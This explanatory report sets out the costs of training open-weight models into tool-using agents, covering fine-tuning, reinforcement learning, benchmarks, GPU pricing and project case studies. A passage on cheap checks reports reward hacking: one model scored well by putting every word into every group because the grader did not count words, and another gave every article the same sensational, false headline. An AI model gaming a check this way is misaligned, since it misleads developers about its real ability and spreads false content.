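# What it costs to train an open-weight model into a capable agent

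## Open-weight models, agents and how training is priced

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen series, Mistral's Devstral and Z.ai's GLM. In its simplest use, such a model answers questions that a person types. An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a command line and reacting to what they return. Turning a question-answering model into a capable agent takes some software and usually further training, and with open weights an outsider can do both without asking the original developer. If a developer releases a model that only answers questions, how much must someone else spend to turn it into a capable agent?

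The cost of training an open-weight model into a capable agent matters to proposals that AI be limited to tools. Supporters want systems that answer, predict or advise while people take the actions, because they think a system that does not act by itself has fewer ways to do harm. A developer who keeps the weights private can maintain this limit, because nobody else can retrain the model. If the weights are public, the limit lasts only until someone pays to remove it. If that costs a few thousand dollars, a hobbyist can do it, and a rule about what developers release achieves little. If it costs tens of millions, only some companies and states can afford it, so a regulator has few actors to monitor.

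### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop, reading its input, acting and observing the result at each step. For example, it might be given a calendar program's code and a report that the program crashes when a user enters 29 February. The model writes a command to search for the function that reads dates, and the output shows the relevant file. The model then writes a short script that enters 29 February, runs it and gets the same crash. It edits a line and runs the project's tests. One of them now fails, so it edits the code again, and it submits the fix once every test passes.

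The model only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold or harness, finds the command in that text, executes it, adds the output to the running record and calls the model again. The scaffold also supplies the standing instructions, the list of tools and a limit on the number of steps. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a bad command does no damage outside it. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), an Allen Institute for AI project to train cheap coding agents, used a plain form of a common scaffold, SWE-agent, with a file viewer, an editor, command-line access and a way to submit the result. It set a limit of 115 steps when generating training data.

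None of this needs training, and some models can already do part of the job with it. Shen and colleagues' starting model was Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. In their published comparison, it solved 24.4% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark before they trained it. Their best trained version solved 49.5% with the same limit on text length.

Qwen 3-32B could already call tools, though. Shen and colleagues preferred it to the older Qwen 2.5 because it was better at this, and they point out that a model cannot work as a coding agent if it cannot reliably write valid tool calls. Other recent coding-agent projects made similar choices, so the reported costs are mostly for improving a weak agent. A model with no tool training would probably cost more to convert, but it is hard to estimate how much more from runs that started with models already able to call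 tools.

### Two training routes

A rollout is one run of the agent on one task. It produces a trajectory, the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' outputs. Both of the main training methods use thousands of trajectories, and choosing between the methods largely means choosing where they come from.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trajectories come from a stronger model, the teacher. Developers give the teacher a large set of tasks, keep the trajectories they consider worth imitating, and train the starting model until it tends to reproduce them. To create tasks, the SWE-smith project, whose recipe Shen and colleagues describe as standard, starts with software that passes all its tests and inserts bugs that make some fail. The teacher tries to repair each bug from a generated description, and the project keeps the repair if the tests pass again.

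The costs of this route therefore include the teacher's output, the sandboxes in which the teacher works and the tests run, and the training itself. Commercial providers charge for a model's output by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Shen and colleagues put SWE-smith's cost at about $0.52 per trajectory with Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. Developers who use an open-weight teacher can run it themselves and pay for hardware instead of tokens. Shen and colleagues usually use GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, which runs on eight Nvidia H100 data-center graphics processors (GPUs), or on two in a compressed form.

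In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without needing a teacher, a check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that earned a reward. An environment consists of a task, the software it runs in and the check that scores the result. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an article for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the system into three parts. The generator runs the current model to produce attempts, called rollouts, the environment returns the rewards, and the trainer computes new weights and sends them to the generator.

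The usual open-source method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt has an advantage, which in its simplest form is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

advantage = reward − group average

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, where a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and two attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25. Subtracting it gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes the successful behavior more likely and the failed behavior less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from attempts the developer has paid for.

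That waste can be large. When Chen and colleagues tested the open-weight model GLM-5, an average of 55% of the problems were solved on every attempt, and the training GPUs spent 74% of the time waiting for usable material. Another test, on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, used 192 GPUs to generate attempts and 64 to train, which shows how counting only the training GPUs can miss most of the hardware. The training GPUs still waited 30% of the time. The system also discarded 60% of the attempts it started, because it launched extra attempts to avoid waiting for the slowest ones. Each live attempt also occupies at least one sandbox. When the team tried 960 attempts at once, which exceeded its account limits, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. These were efficiency tests on very large models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a small run would waste.

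The routes also differ in how much they can improve a model. According to Shen and colleagues, a student model generally performs no better than its teacher, with modest exceptions. A developer who already has the best model therefore has no better one to copy and may need reinforcement learning to improve it further. But reinforcement learning works badly on a model that almost never succeeds, because there is little success to reinforce. Many developers fine-tune on a teacher's trajectories first and then switch to reinforcement learning.

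LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. It reduces the memory needed for training, and so often the number of GPUs, but the developer must still obtain the trajectories.

### What the scores mean

A training cost is only useful alongside a measure of how capable the resulting agent is. For coding agents, that measure is most often SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users and programmers reported in public Python projects. The agent gets the problem description and the code, and must produce a fix that makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Human annotators checked that each task is solvable and that its tests are sound. The set is narrower than its size suggests because 231 of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

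Terminal-Bench is a series of benchmarks made up of command-line tasks, which can include programming, setting up software and processing data. Shen and colleagues call it more comprehensive than SWE-bench, but chose SWE-bench because more methods and models have scores on it and researchers know its pitfalls better. The versions of Terminal-Bench differ, so their scores are not comparable. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one of the leading models, scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June 2026.

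Results on both benchmarks usually appear as pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves with a single attempt. An agent that solves a task one time in four has a 99% chance of at least one success in sixteen tries, so a pass@16 score can make a mediocre agent look excellent. Pass@1 scores also vary between evaluations. Shen and colleagues averaged three runs for each of their results, and the standard deviation for their best model was 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

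Context length, the amount of text in tokens that the model can take into account at once, can matter far more. Every file the agent opens and every error message uses some of it, and coding trajectories often need 32,000 tokens or more. Shen and colleagues list Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, at 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000. They replicated the first two results themselves, but not the third. The weights are the same in each case, so the 18-point gain comes from context alone. It is not far short of the 25 points that their best training run added to Qwen 3-32B.

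The scaffold changes a score too. Some scaffolds keep only the last few tool replies, which lets an agent work for longer within a short context. Others cut long outputs, each by its own rule. Shen and colleagues kept the whole history when they compared models, so that the stated context length was the real one. Reports of cost per point of performance therefore need to state the context length and scaffold. Otherwise, a run may look cheaper only because the agent was tested under more favorable conditions.

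### The basic calculation

The unit of hardware cost is the GPU-hour, one GPU in use for one hour, and it means little without the type of GPU. The basic formula is

cost = GPUs × hours × hourly price + teacher tokens + sandboxes

An invented example: a developer rents eight H100s for ten hours at $2 per GPU-hour. That is 80 GPU-hours, or $160.

That sum assumes the training examples were free. Suppose instead that the developer buys 5,000 trajectories at $0.52 each, the figure Shen and colleagues calculated for SWE-smith, for a total of $2,600. If each trajectory also occupied a sandbox for 20 minutes, at an invented price of $0.10 an hour, that adds about $167. The total is now roughly $2,930, and the training GPUs account for less than 6% of it. A low figure for "training" may therefore leave out most of the cost if someone else had already paid for the data.

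When a developer runs an open-weight teacher on rented GPUs, those GPU-hours go in the formula's hardware term, and the token charge is set to zero to avoid counting the same expense twice. In reinforcement learning, the number of GPUs includes those used by the generator as well as those used for training. The 235-billion-parameter test with 64 training GPUs and 192 generating GPUs used 256 in total, which comes to $512 an hour at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, whether or not the GPUs were busy.

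### What an H100 costs by the hour

Many papers price an H100 at about $2 an hour. Shen and colleagues report a total cost of $2,000 for 40 GPU-days, or $2.08 per GPU-hour. About $2 was a reasonable price for a buyer who committed for a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives one-year contract prices of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026.

That hourly price is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies was $2.74 an hour on October 16. The median advertised price for on-demand rental that week was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. Large clouds can charge much more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid capacity from Amazon Web Services at about $5.97.

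The hardware cost of the hypothetical 80 GPU-hour run is then $219 at the transaction price, $282 at the median advertised price and $478 at Amazon's price, compared with $160 at $2 per GPU-hour. Restating an old $2 estimate at the October 2026 transaction price adds 37% to its hardware cost. The result is still provisional, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and prices have moved in both directions before.

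### Run cost and project cost

Even when applied in full, the formula covers only what the developer chose to count. The run cost covers the one training run that produced the published model, plus its training data where the source states that cost. The project cost also includes failed runs, pilot experiments, evaluation, staff and building environments. Published figures are usually run costs.

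Shen and colleagues' project illustrates the difference. They report having 32 GPUs and three researchers. Their headline figure of 40 GPU-days, which includes generating the data, would occupy those GPUs for 30 hours. But the project also generated more than 200,000 trajectories, one batch of which took several days, and trained many other versions of the model to find out which parts of the method mattered. Someone copying the finished recipe could hope to pay close to the run cost, while someone developing a new one would also have to pay for the experiments needed to find it.

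## Low-cost reasoning models and narrow agents

The cheapest well-known training runs date from early 2025 and taught models to reason rather than to act. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can try an approach, check the result and start again. OpenAI's o1-preview popularized the technique in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind. Around the same time, groups at the University of California, Berkeley reported training models with some of the same abilities for $30 to $4,500. Developers have since used similar methods to train agents for a single kind of task, often with less than $200 of GPU time.

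### Reasoning for $30 to $4,500

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyZero* that their experiment cost less than $30. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on multiplication and on number puzzles from the television game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 25 + 7 × 3. They started with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

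The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, without any worked examples. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, they needed only the base model, a prompt and a ground-truth reward, which is a score based on whether the answer is correct. For Countdown, a short program can check the answer by doing the arithmetic. The model began with dummy outputs and later learned to test its answers and revise them. In the example above, it might add all three numbers, find that 35 is too low and try multiplying 7 by 3. Attempts that include such checks reach the target more often and so earn more reward, which leads the model to check its answers more often as training continues.

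A version with 0.5 billion parameters did not learn to check its answers. It guessed once and stopped, whether or not the guess was right. This is probably because so small a model almost never checked an answer by chance, which left no checking to reinforce. Training could reward only lucky guesses, which teaches the model to guess. Models with 1.5 billion parameters did learn useful techniques, and those with 3 to 7 billion found the answer in fewer steps.

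Pan and colleagues' instructions call for two GPUs for the 3-billion-parameter model but give no GPU type or running time. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 would buy 15 GPU-hours, or seven and a half hours on two GPUs.

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025) also used supervised training, but started from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model. The team checked the teacher's math answers against known solutions, ran tests on its code, and discarded the wrong answers. They had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model, rewrite the rest in a consistent format. Training on about 17,000 examples took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours. The stated cost of about $450 implies a price of $2.96 per GPU-hour. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, the same hours would cost $416.

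Sky-T1's score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview. The competition has only 30 problems, so Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by one problem. On medium-difficulty problems in LiveCodeBench, a test of programming puzzles, its score rose from 40.8% to 56.8%, again slightly above o1-preview's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 56.8%, well below o1-preview's 75.2%.

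The $450 covers only the final training run. It leaves out the GPU time for the teacher, the GPT-4o-mini calls and several earlier attempts. The team first tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which improved only modestly and often produced repetitive output. An early 32-billion-parameter version, trained on just 3,000 to 4,000 math problems, scored 43.3% on AIME. Adding code examples lowered that to 36.7%, and the team had to find harder math and coding problems to recover the loss.

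Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems with answers that software could check. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. They put the cost at $4,500, or $1.18 per GPU-hour. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

To save money, they limited the length of the model's answers at first and raised the limit twice during training, eventually to 24,000 tokens. Early in training, long answers are expensive to generate and often fail to reach a correct solution. They also saved money by starting from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. That earlier training explains how a model this small could handle competition math when NovaSky's 14-billion-parameter attempts had gained so little.

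Sky-T1 and DeepScaleR reached almost the same AIME score, but DeepScaleR cost ten times as much to train. Part of the difference in cost comes from their methods. Sky-T1 was trained to copy solutions, which takes far less computing than generating thousands of attempts and learning from the good ones, as DeepScaleR did. But DeepScaleR is about a twentieth of the size, so it is much cheaper to run. Neither training cost includes what others spent on the reasoning model that each project depended on.

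### Did anyone recreate DeepSeek for $30?

The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have "replicated the R1 model for under $30". The article also quotes Pan's narrower claim, "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game". R1-Zero is an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning.

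TinyZero reproduced an important effect that DeepSeek had found, in which a base model rewarded only for correct answers can develop habits such as checking its own work. Pan and colleagues saw this happen in a small model trained on puzzles, using hardware that a student could rent. Their model did not acquire R1's wide range of abilities in math, programming and general questions, and the experiment was not designed to produce them. R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as TinyZero.

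Luo and colleagues estimated that directly repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiments would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, even with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the hourly price they paid, that is about $83,000, more than 2,700 times TinyZero's budget. They also noted that DeepSeek had not published its exact recipe or the systems it used.

The claim also fits the other two projects poorly. NovaSky published Sky-T1 before R1 came out and compared it with o1-preview. DeepScaleR started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

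### From one reply to many steps

TinyZero and its successors work through each problem in a single reply. A Countdown puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and when the model revises a guess, it reacts only to its own text. An agent has to use tools to find information it was not given, and it cannot predict what they will return. It can also make mistakes that change the situation, such as deleting a file it needs later.

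Skill at programming puzzles does not guarantee skill at agentic software work, or vice versa. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, tested several models on LiveCodeBench, where the model writes a program in one reply, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it works as an agent to fix software issues. Qwen3-32B solved 61.1% of the puzzles but only 8.4% of the issues. Klear-AgentForge-8B, which is a quarter of the size and which its developers trained as a coding agent, solved 21.7% of the puzzles and 26.6% of the issues. The 8.4% probably understates Qwen3-32B's ability, since Shen and colleagues measured 24.4% in their own setting, but even that is below the smaller model's score.

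Much of the method still carried over to agents. NovaSky's filter, which kept only the teacher answers that passed a check, works equally well on trajectories, and SWE-smith filters its repairs the same way. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at the end of an attempt, whether or not the attempt includes tool calls. Xu and colleagues trained Klear-AgentForge-8B further with GRPO, the group-comparison method, rewarding fixes that passed every test. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose to 28.0%, and to 30.2% when they also trained it to recognize which of two similar trajectories had led to a given fix.

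The software carried over too. TinyZero runs on veRL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, and Luo and colleagues credit a heavily modified version of it in *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (2025). To train an agent, such software also has to run the scaffold's loop of tool calls and replies. It should exclude the replies from the training signal, because the model needs to learn how to use a search result, not how to predict its wording. Free tools now handle much of this. OpenPipe, a company that helps developers train their own models, publishes ART, an open-source trainer that lets a developer run the agent on a laptop while the training runs on a temporary GPU machine.

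### Agents for a single kind of task

OpenPipe's demonstration of ART is an email assistant called ART·E. When a user asks a question, such as when a colleague plans to move, the agent searches the inbox, reads the promising messages and answers. Corbitt's 2025 conference talk, *How to Train Your Agent*, put the cost at about $80 of GPU time and a week of work by an engineer experienced in reinforcement learning. The starting model was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025) lists the hardware as a single H100. At $2 an hour, $80 would pay for 40 hours on that GPU.

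The training material was almost free. For inboxes, the team used about 500,000 emails that became public during the court cases over the energy company Enron. They gave batches of 20 emails to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote questions a user might ask and the answers to them. The team removed unrealistic questions and kept a few thousand. During training, another language model compared each of the agent's answers with the correct one. The reward also included smaller terms, about eight in all. One favored taking fewer steps, and another scored a wrong answer below "I don't know".

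The agent started well behind the commercial models and finished at 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best model the team prompted without training. It was also much cheaper to use. A thousand searches with o3 cost $55, so the GPU bill for training equals the cost of about 1,450 o3 searches. The engineer's week, at an assumed $100 an hour, adds $4,000, or fifty times the GPU bill.

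ART·E is a favorable case, and cheap training can also do little or even make a model worse. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports four runs that cost between $24 and $108 each, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. All four used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. Two of the runs trained the model to use websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. One used supervised fine-tuning on existing demonstrations, which cost $60 and raised the model's success rate on the WebArena-Lite benchmark from 25.0% to 32.9%. The other had the model attempt the tasks and then trained it on its better attempts, which cost $76 and reached 37.9%.

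The household runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which the agent finds, cleans, heats and puts away objects. The $24 run lowered the success rate from 66.4% to 58.5%, possibly because it trained the model on its own first attempts, including the failures. The $108 run started from that weakened model and reached 73.5%, so that result cost $132 in total.

Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments as comparisons for their own method, which gives the agent a growing set of written lessons from earlier steps without changing the model's weights. With the same model, it achieved 57.8% on the web tasks and 88.1% on the household tasks. Adding the agent's past interactions to its input gave 43.2% and 76.4%, which also beats all four training runs. The evaluation settings differed somewhat, since the trained household models saw two worked examples and the model from the $108 run made two attempts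 at each task instead of five, but the gaps on the web tasks are large. Someone who wants a better agent at this price might do well to improve the scaffold first.

Data can take up much of a small budget for training a search agent. In *SearchSkill*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching a collection of text. Before each search, the model picks a written instruction card, such as one that tells it to identify an unnamed person before looking up their birthplace. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA took 1.2 hours on four H20 GPUs, or 4.8 GPU-hours. The published budget of 9 to 11 GPU-hours is about twice that, which is consistent with using a machine with eight H20s and leaving half of them idle. At $2 per GPU-hour, the published budget for this stage comes to $18 to $22.

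Producing the examples cost far more. The team spent $416 on calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which wrote the cards and many of the trajectories, and used 48 to 80 H20-hours to generate and check attempts. Including training, the total was $530 to $598, although the same data then served four models. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 33.0% for a prompted search agent without training. When Qwen wrote its own cards and examples, which removed the GPT-5.4 bill, accuracy was 38.6%, about the same as Search-R1, an earlier search agent trained by reinforcement learning.

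Hu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which took 22 to 83 H20 GPU-hours per run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the longest run would cost about $166, many times more than the fine-tuning before it. The added training did not help. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the four benchmarks that require several linked searches fell from 35.4% to 34.2%, as training changed 6.5% of answers from wrong to right and 7.6% from right to wrong. The 3-billion-parameter models' scores barely changed.

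The table lists these runs. The dollar figures use Zhao and colleagues' rate of $2 per H20-hour; applying it to Hu and colleagues' hours is an assumption. The ART·E figure is Corbitt's own.

| Task and training | Starting model | GPU time | Cost | Score before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email search, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-14B | One H100, hours not stated | About $80 (stated) | Below o3's 90%, then 96% | Corbitt |
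| Websites, supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 29.8 H20-hours | $60 (stated) | 25.0%, then 32.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Websites, training on own attempts | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.0 H20-hours | $76 (stated) | 25.0%, then 37.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Household simulation, supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.2 H20-hours | $24 (stated) | 66.4%, then 58.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
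| Household simulation, both stages | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 H20-hours | $132 (calculated) | 66.4%, then 73.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Text search, fine-tuning with its data | Qwen2.5-7B | 57 to 91 H20-hours | $530 to $598, including $416 for GPT-5.4 (calculated) | 33.0% with prompting, then 42.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| Text search, added reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model above | About 83 H20-hours | $166 (calculated) | 35.4%, then 34.2% on four benchmarks | Hu and colleagues |

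Developers can avoid some of the data cost by inventing the tools as well as the tasks. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, had a teacher model write whole conversations between a user and an assistant with tools. The teacher first writes a sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a film's showtimes and then booking a ticket. It then writes a request that mentions only the booking, so that a model trained on the conversation has to work out the missing step. To check the request, the teacher tries to recover the tool calls from it alone, and the system drops the example if important calls are missing. The teacher also makes up the tools' replies, so nobody has to build or host real tools.

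Training on 5,000 such examples raised the score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 9.3% to 35.5% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use in conversations. The main teacher was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. In a test with 2,000 examples, Llama scored 26.4% when trained on data from the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B and 28.5% when trained on data from the larger teacher. Crouse and colleagues note that the smaller teacher runs on a consumer laptop, so someone willing to wait could produce the data without renting a GPU.

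### What narrowness buys

These agents are cheap to train partly because their trajectories are short. In Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the agent could take up to five turns, with up to 192 tokens for each action and 1,400 for each set of search results, or about 8,000 tokens in total. ART·E's average peaked at just over six turns and was lower by the end. Coding trajectories often need 32,000 tokens or more, and Shen and colleagues allowed 115 steps. Generating attempts can take most of the GPU time in reinforcement learning, so a shorter task can reduce the largest part of the training cost.

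Answers to a narrow task can also be cheap to check. Hu and colleagues compare a short answer with a reference answer, and Corbitt's team asks a language model whether two answers agree. Neither method needs the separate sandbox and test run that a software fix requires. But models can often exploit cheap checks. Corbitt describes another OpenPipe project, in which a model had to sort 16 words into four groups of four. Its score suddenly jumped because it had started to put every word in every group, and the checking program didn't count the words in each group. A model that wrote headlines for a technology forum learned to give every article the same sensational and false title. The team caught both problems by reading what the models produced, so staff time offsets part of the savings on checking.

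Finally, a specialized model can be small. ART·E has 14 billion parameters, and the search agents have 3 or 7 billion. Such models fit on one or a few GPUs and generate text quickly, which makes every attempt cheaper. They can beat much larger models on the task they were trained for because they do not need to be good at anything else.

Narrow agents trained at low cost are usually not capable general agents. Crouse and colleagues also tested their Llama model on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Its score rose from 6.1% to 14.7% on the retail tasks but fell from 26.0% to 23.0% on the airline tasks. Hu and colleagues spent several hundred dollars training a 7-billion-parameter agent that was decent at searching a fixed text collection. They then gave it live web search and tested it on the two easier levels of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants. It averaged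 9.0%, up from 4.8% for the starting model.

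## Software agents trained on a stronger model's transcripts

A software agent has to navigate thousands of unfamiliar files, decide what to change and avoid breaking anything else. The cheapest documented way to train an open-weight model to do this is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's transcripts. Reported costs range from about $1,300 for an agent that specializes in one codebase to $130,000 for the training data alone in a much larger project.

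### Finding and creating tasks

The code for training tasks is free because GitHub hosts a huge number of public repositories, each containing a project and its full history of changes, but getting old code to run is harder than finding it.

In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected real problems that programmers had already fixed. They began with 151,472 repositories and kept the 8,472 whose records were complete. These yielded 146,568 fixes, each linked to a reported issue and including changes to the tests. In 84% of cases, the software failed to install with the team's standard commands. The team then ran the tests before and after each remaining fix and kept the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 10,169 tasks. Each task has its own disk image with the software installed, and the images total 11.9 terabytes. This work takes processor time, storage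 and engineering, but no GPUs.

Inserting bugs yields far more tasks per repository. *SWE-smith* (2025) offers 50,000 tasks from only 128 repositories. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on this data, solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The tools for finding and altering functions work only on Python, but the same strategy could work for other languages.

Researchers disagree about whether training on inserted bugs works as well as training on real ones. In a controlled comparison in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), models trained on SWE-smith's inserted bugs did slightly worse than models trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues. Training on the paper's own large collection of real tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

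*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories from each, and SWE-smith ranked first overall. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 32.3% after training on SWE-smith tasks and 0% after training on the lowest-ranked source. A poor choice of tasks can therefore waste the whole training budget.

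The best source of training tasks also depends on the target benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, training on SWE-smith tasks led to a score of 6.4%, compared with 10.9% for questions from Super User, a help site for computer users. Raoof and colleagues ended up mixing four sources.

### Replacing tests with line overlap

Shen and colleagues found a way to skip the tests. In a blog post about SERA, Dettmers, one of its authors, explains that one person was doing most of the work at that stage, so the team could not feasibly build the infrastructure to run tests. They first accepted trajectories that might be wrong to save effort, and later built the whole method around them.

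The teacher is told that a randomly chosen function in a working codebase has a certain type of bug, drawn from a list of 51, although nobody has inserted one. The teacher explores the code and usually finds something to improve, such as an unhandled edge case, inaccurate documentation or clumsy logic. This first rollout produces a trajectory, T1, and a patch, P1, which lists the lines the teacher added or removed.

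Next, the teacher reads T1 and writes a request for the same change, in the style of a request on GitHub. It then starts again from the original code with only this request to go on, and produces a second trajectory, T2, and a second patch, P2. The score for the second attempt is the share of P1's changed lines that also appear in P2:

r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

If P1 changes eight lines and P2 reproduces six of them, r is 0.75. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if it is between 0 and 1, and unverified if it is 0. The measure is crude, since a patch that reproduces all eight lines scores 1 even if it adds forty unrelated ones, and a correct solution written differently can score 0. Even so, line overlap correlated very closely with passing the tests across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified.

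This method can draw many tasks from one project. Dettmers points out that a codebase with 1,000 functions and 51 bug types allows 51,000 different prompts. The method also works on private code with few or no tests.

More surprisingly, the check itself made no measurable difference. Shen and colleagues trained models on up to 7,400 trajectories that met different overlap thresholds, and the models scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Completely unverified trajectories worked as well as the most strictly selected ones, and so did trajectories from the first rollout, which have no reference patch to match.

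This evidence is limited because the team evaluated each setting only three times. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.066, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the team could have missed a small benefit from checking. Shen and colleagues suggest that checking may matter more for better agents. Early in training, a model may mainly be learning to navigate a codebase and turn a request into an edit, and it can learn these skills from flawed attempts. Once it has them, it may need correct examples to improve further. The researchers could not test this at their scale.

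*Open coding agents*, the Allen Institute's announcement of SERA, says that it matters more for training data to resemble how a developer works than for the code to be correct. The teacher's reasoning seems to be an important part of that workflow. When Shen and colleagues removed it from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the trained model's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

### What one trajectory costs

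Shen and colleagues break down the cost of a trajectory for SWE-smith and for three versions of SERA. Two of the SERA versions use the teacher through an API, where the provider runs the model on its own hardware and charges by the token. The third runs the teacher on rented H100s at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Cost per trajectory | SWE-smith, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SERA, GLM-4.5-Air by API | SERA, GLM-4.6 by API | SERA, GLM-4.5-Air self-hosted |
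|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read context | $0.225 | $0.023 | $0.082 | – |
| New tool output | $0.073 | $0.005 | $0.015 | – |
| Text the teacher writes | $0.115 | $0.008 | $0.017 | – |
| Writing the bug report | $0.054 | – | – | – |
| GPU time for the teacher | – | – | – | $0.131 |
| Training the student | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 |
| Total | $0.523 | $0.092 | $0.170 | $0.187 |

The $0.52 for SWE-smith includes training; the data alone costs $0.47. Training accounts for 61% of the total cost with the cheapest teacher but only 11% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so most of SERA's savings come from using a cheaper teacher.

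Re-read context dominates the token count because a language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time the teacher takes a step, the scaffold sends it the entire record so far. Suppose a trajectory reaches 32,000 tokens over 35 calls and grows by the same amount, about 914 tokens, each time. The second call re-reads 914 tokens, the third re-reads 1,828, and so on:

914 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 34) = 914 × 595 ≈ 544,000 tokens

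Shen and colleagues' estimate from real trajectories is higher, at about 749,000 tokens, presumably because the standing instructions and the first files the agent opens come early in the record, so the agent re-reads them on every later call. These re-read tokens are 96% of all tokens billed, while the teacher's own text is 1%. The amount re-read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the number of equal-sized steps roughly quadruples it.

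Without caching, re-reading would have cost $2.25 per trajectory instead of $0.22. Providers can store the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed and charge less when the same text appears again. Anthropic charged $0.30 per million tokens for cached text and $3 for new text.

Self-hosting takes 0.065 GPU-hours per trajectory, and the $0.056 of training takes another 0.028. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the self-hosted total rises from $0.19 to $0.26 per trajectory.

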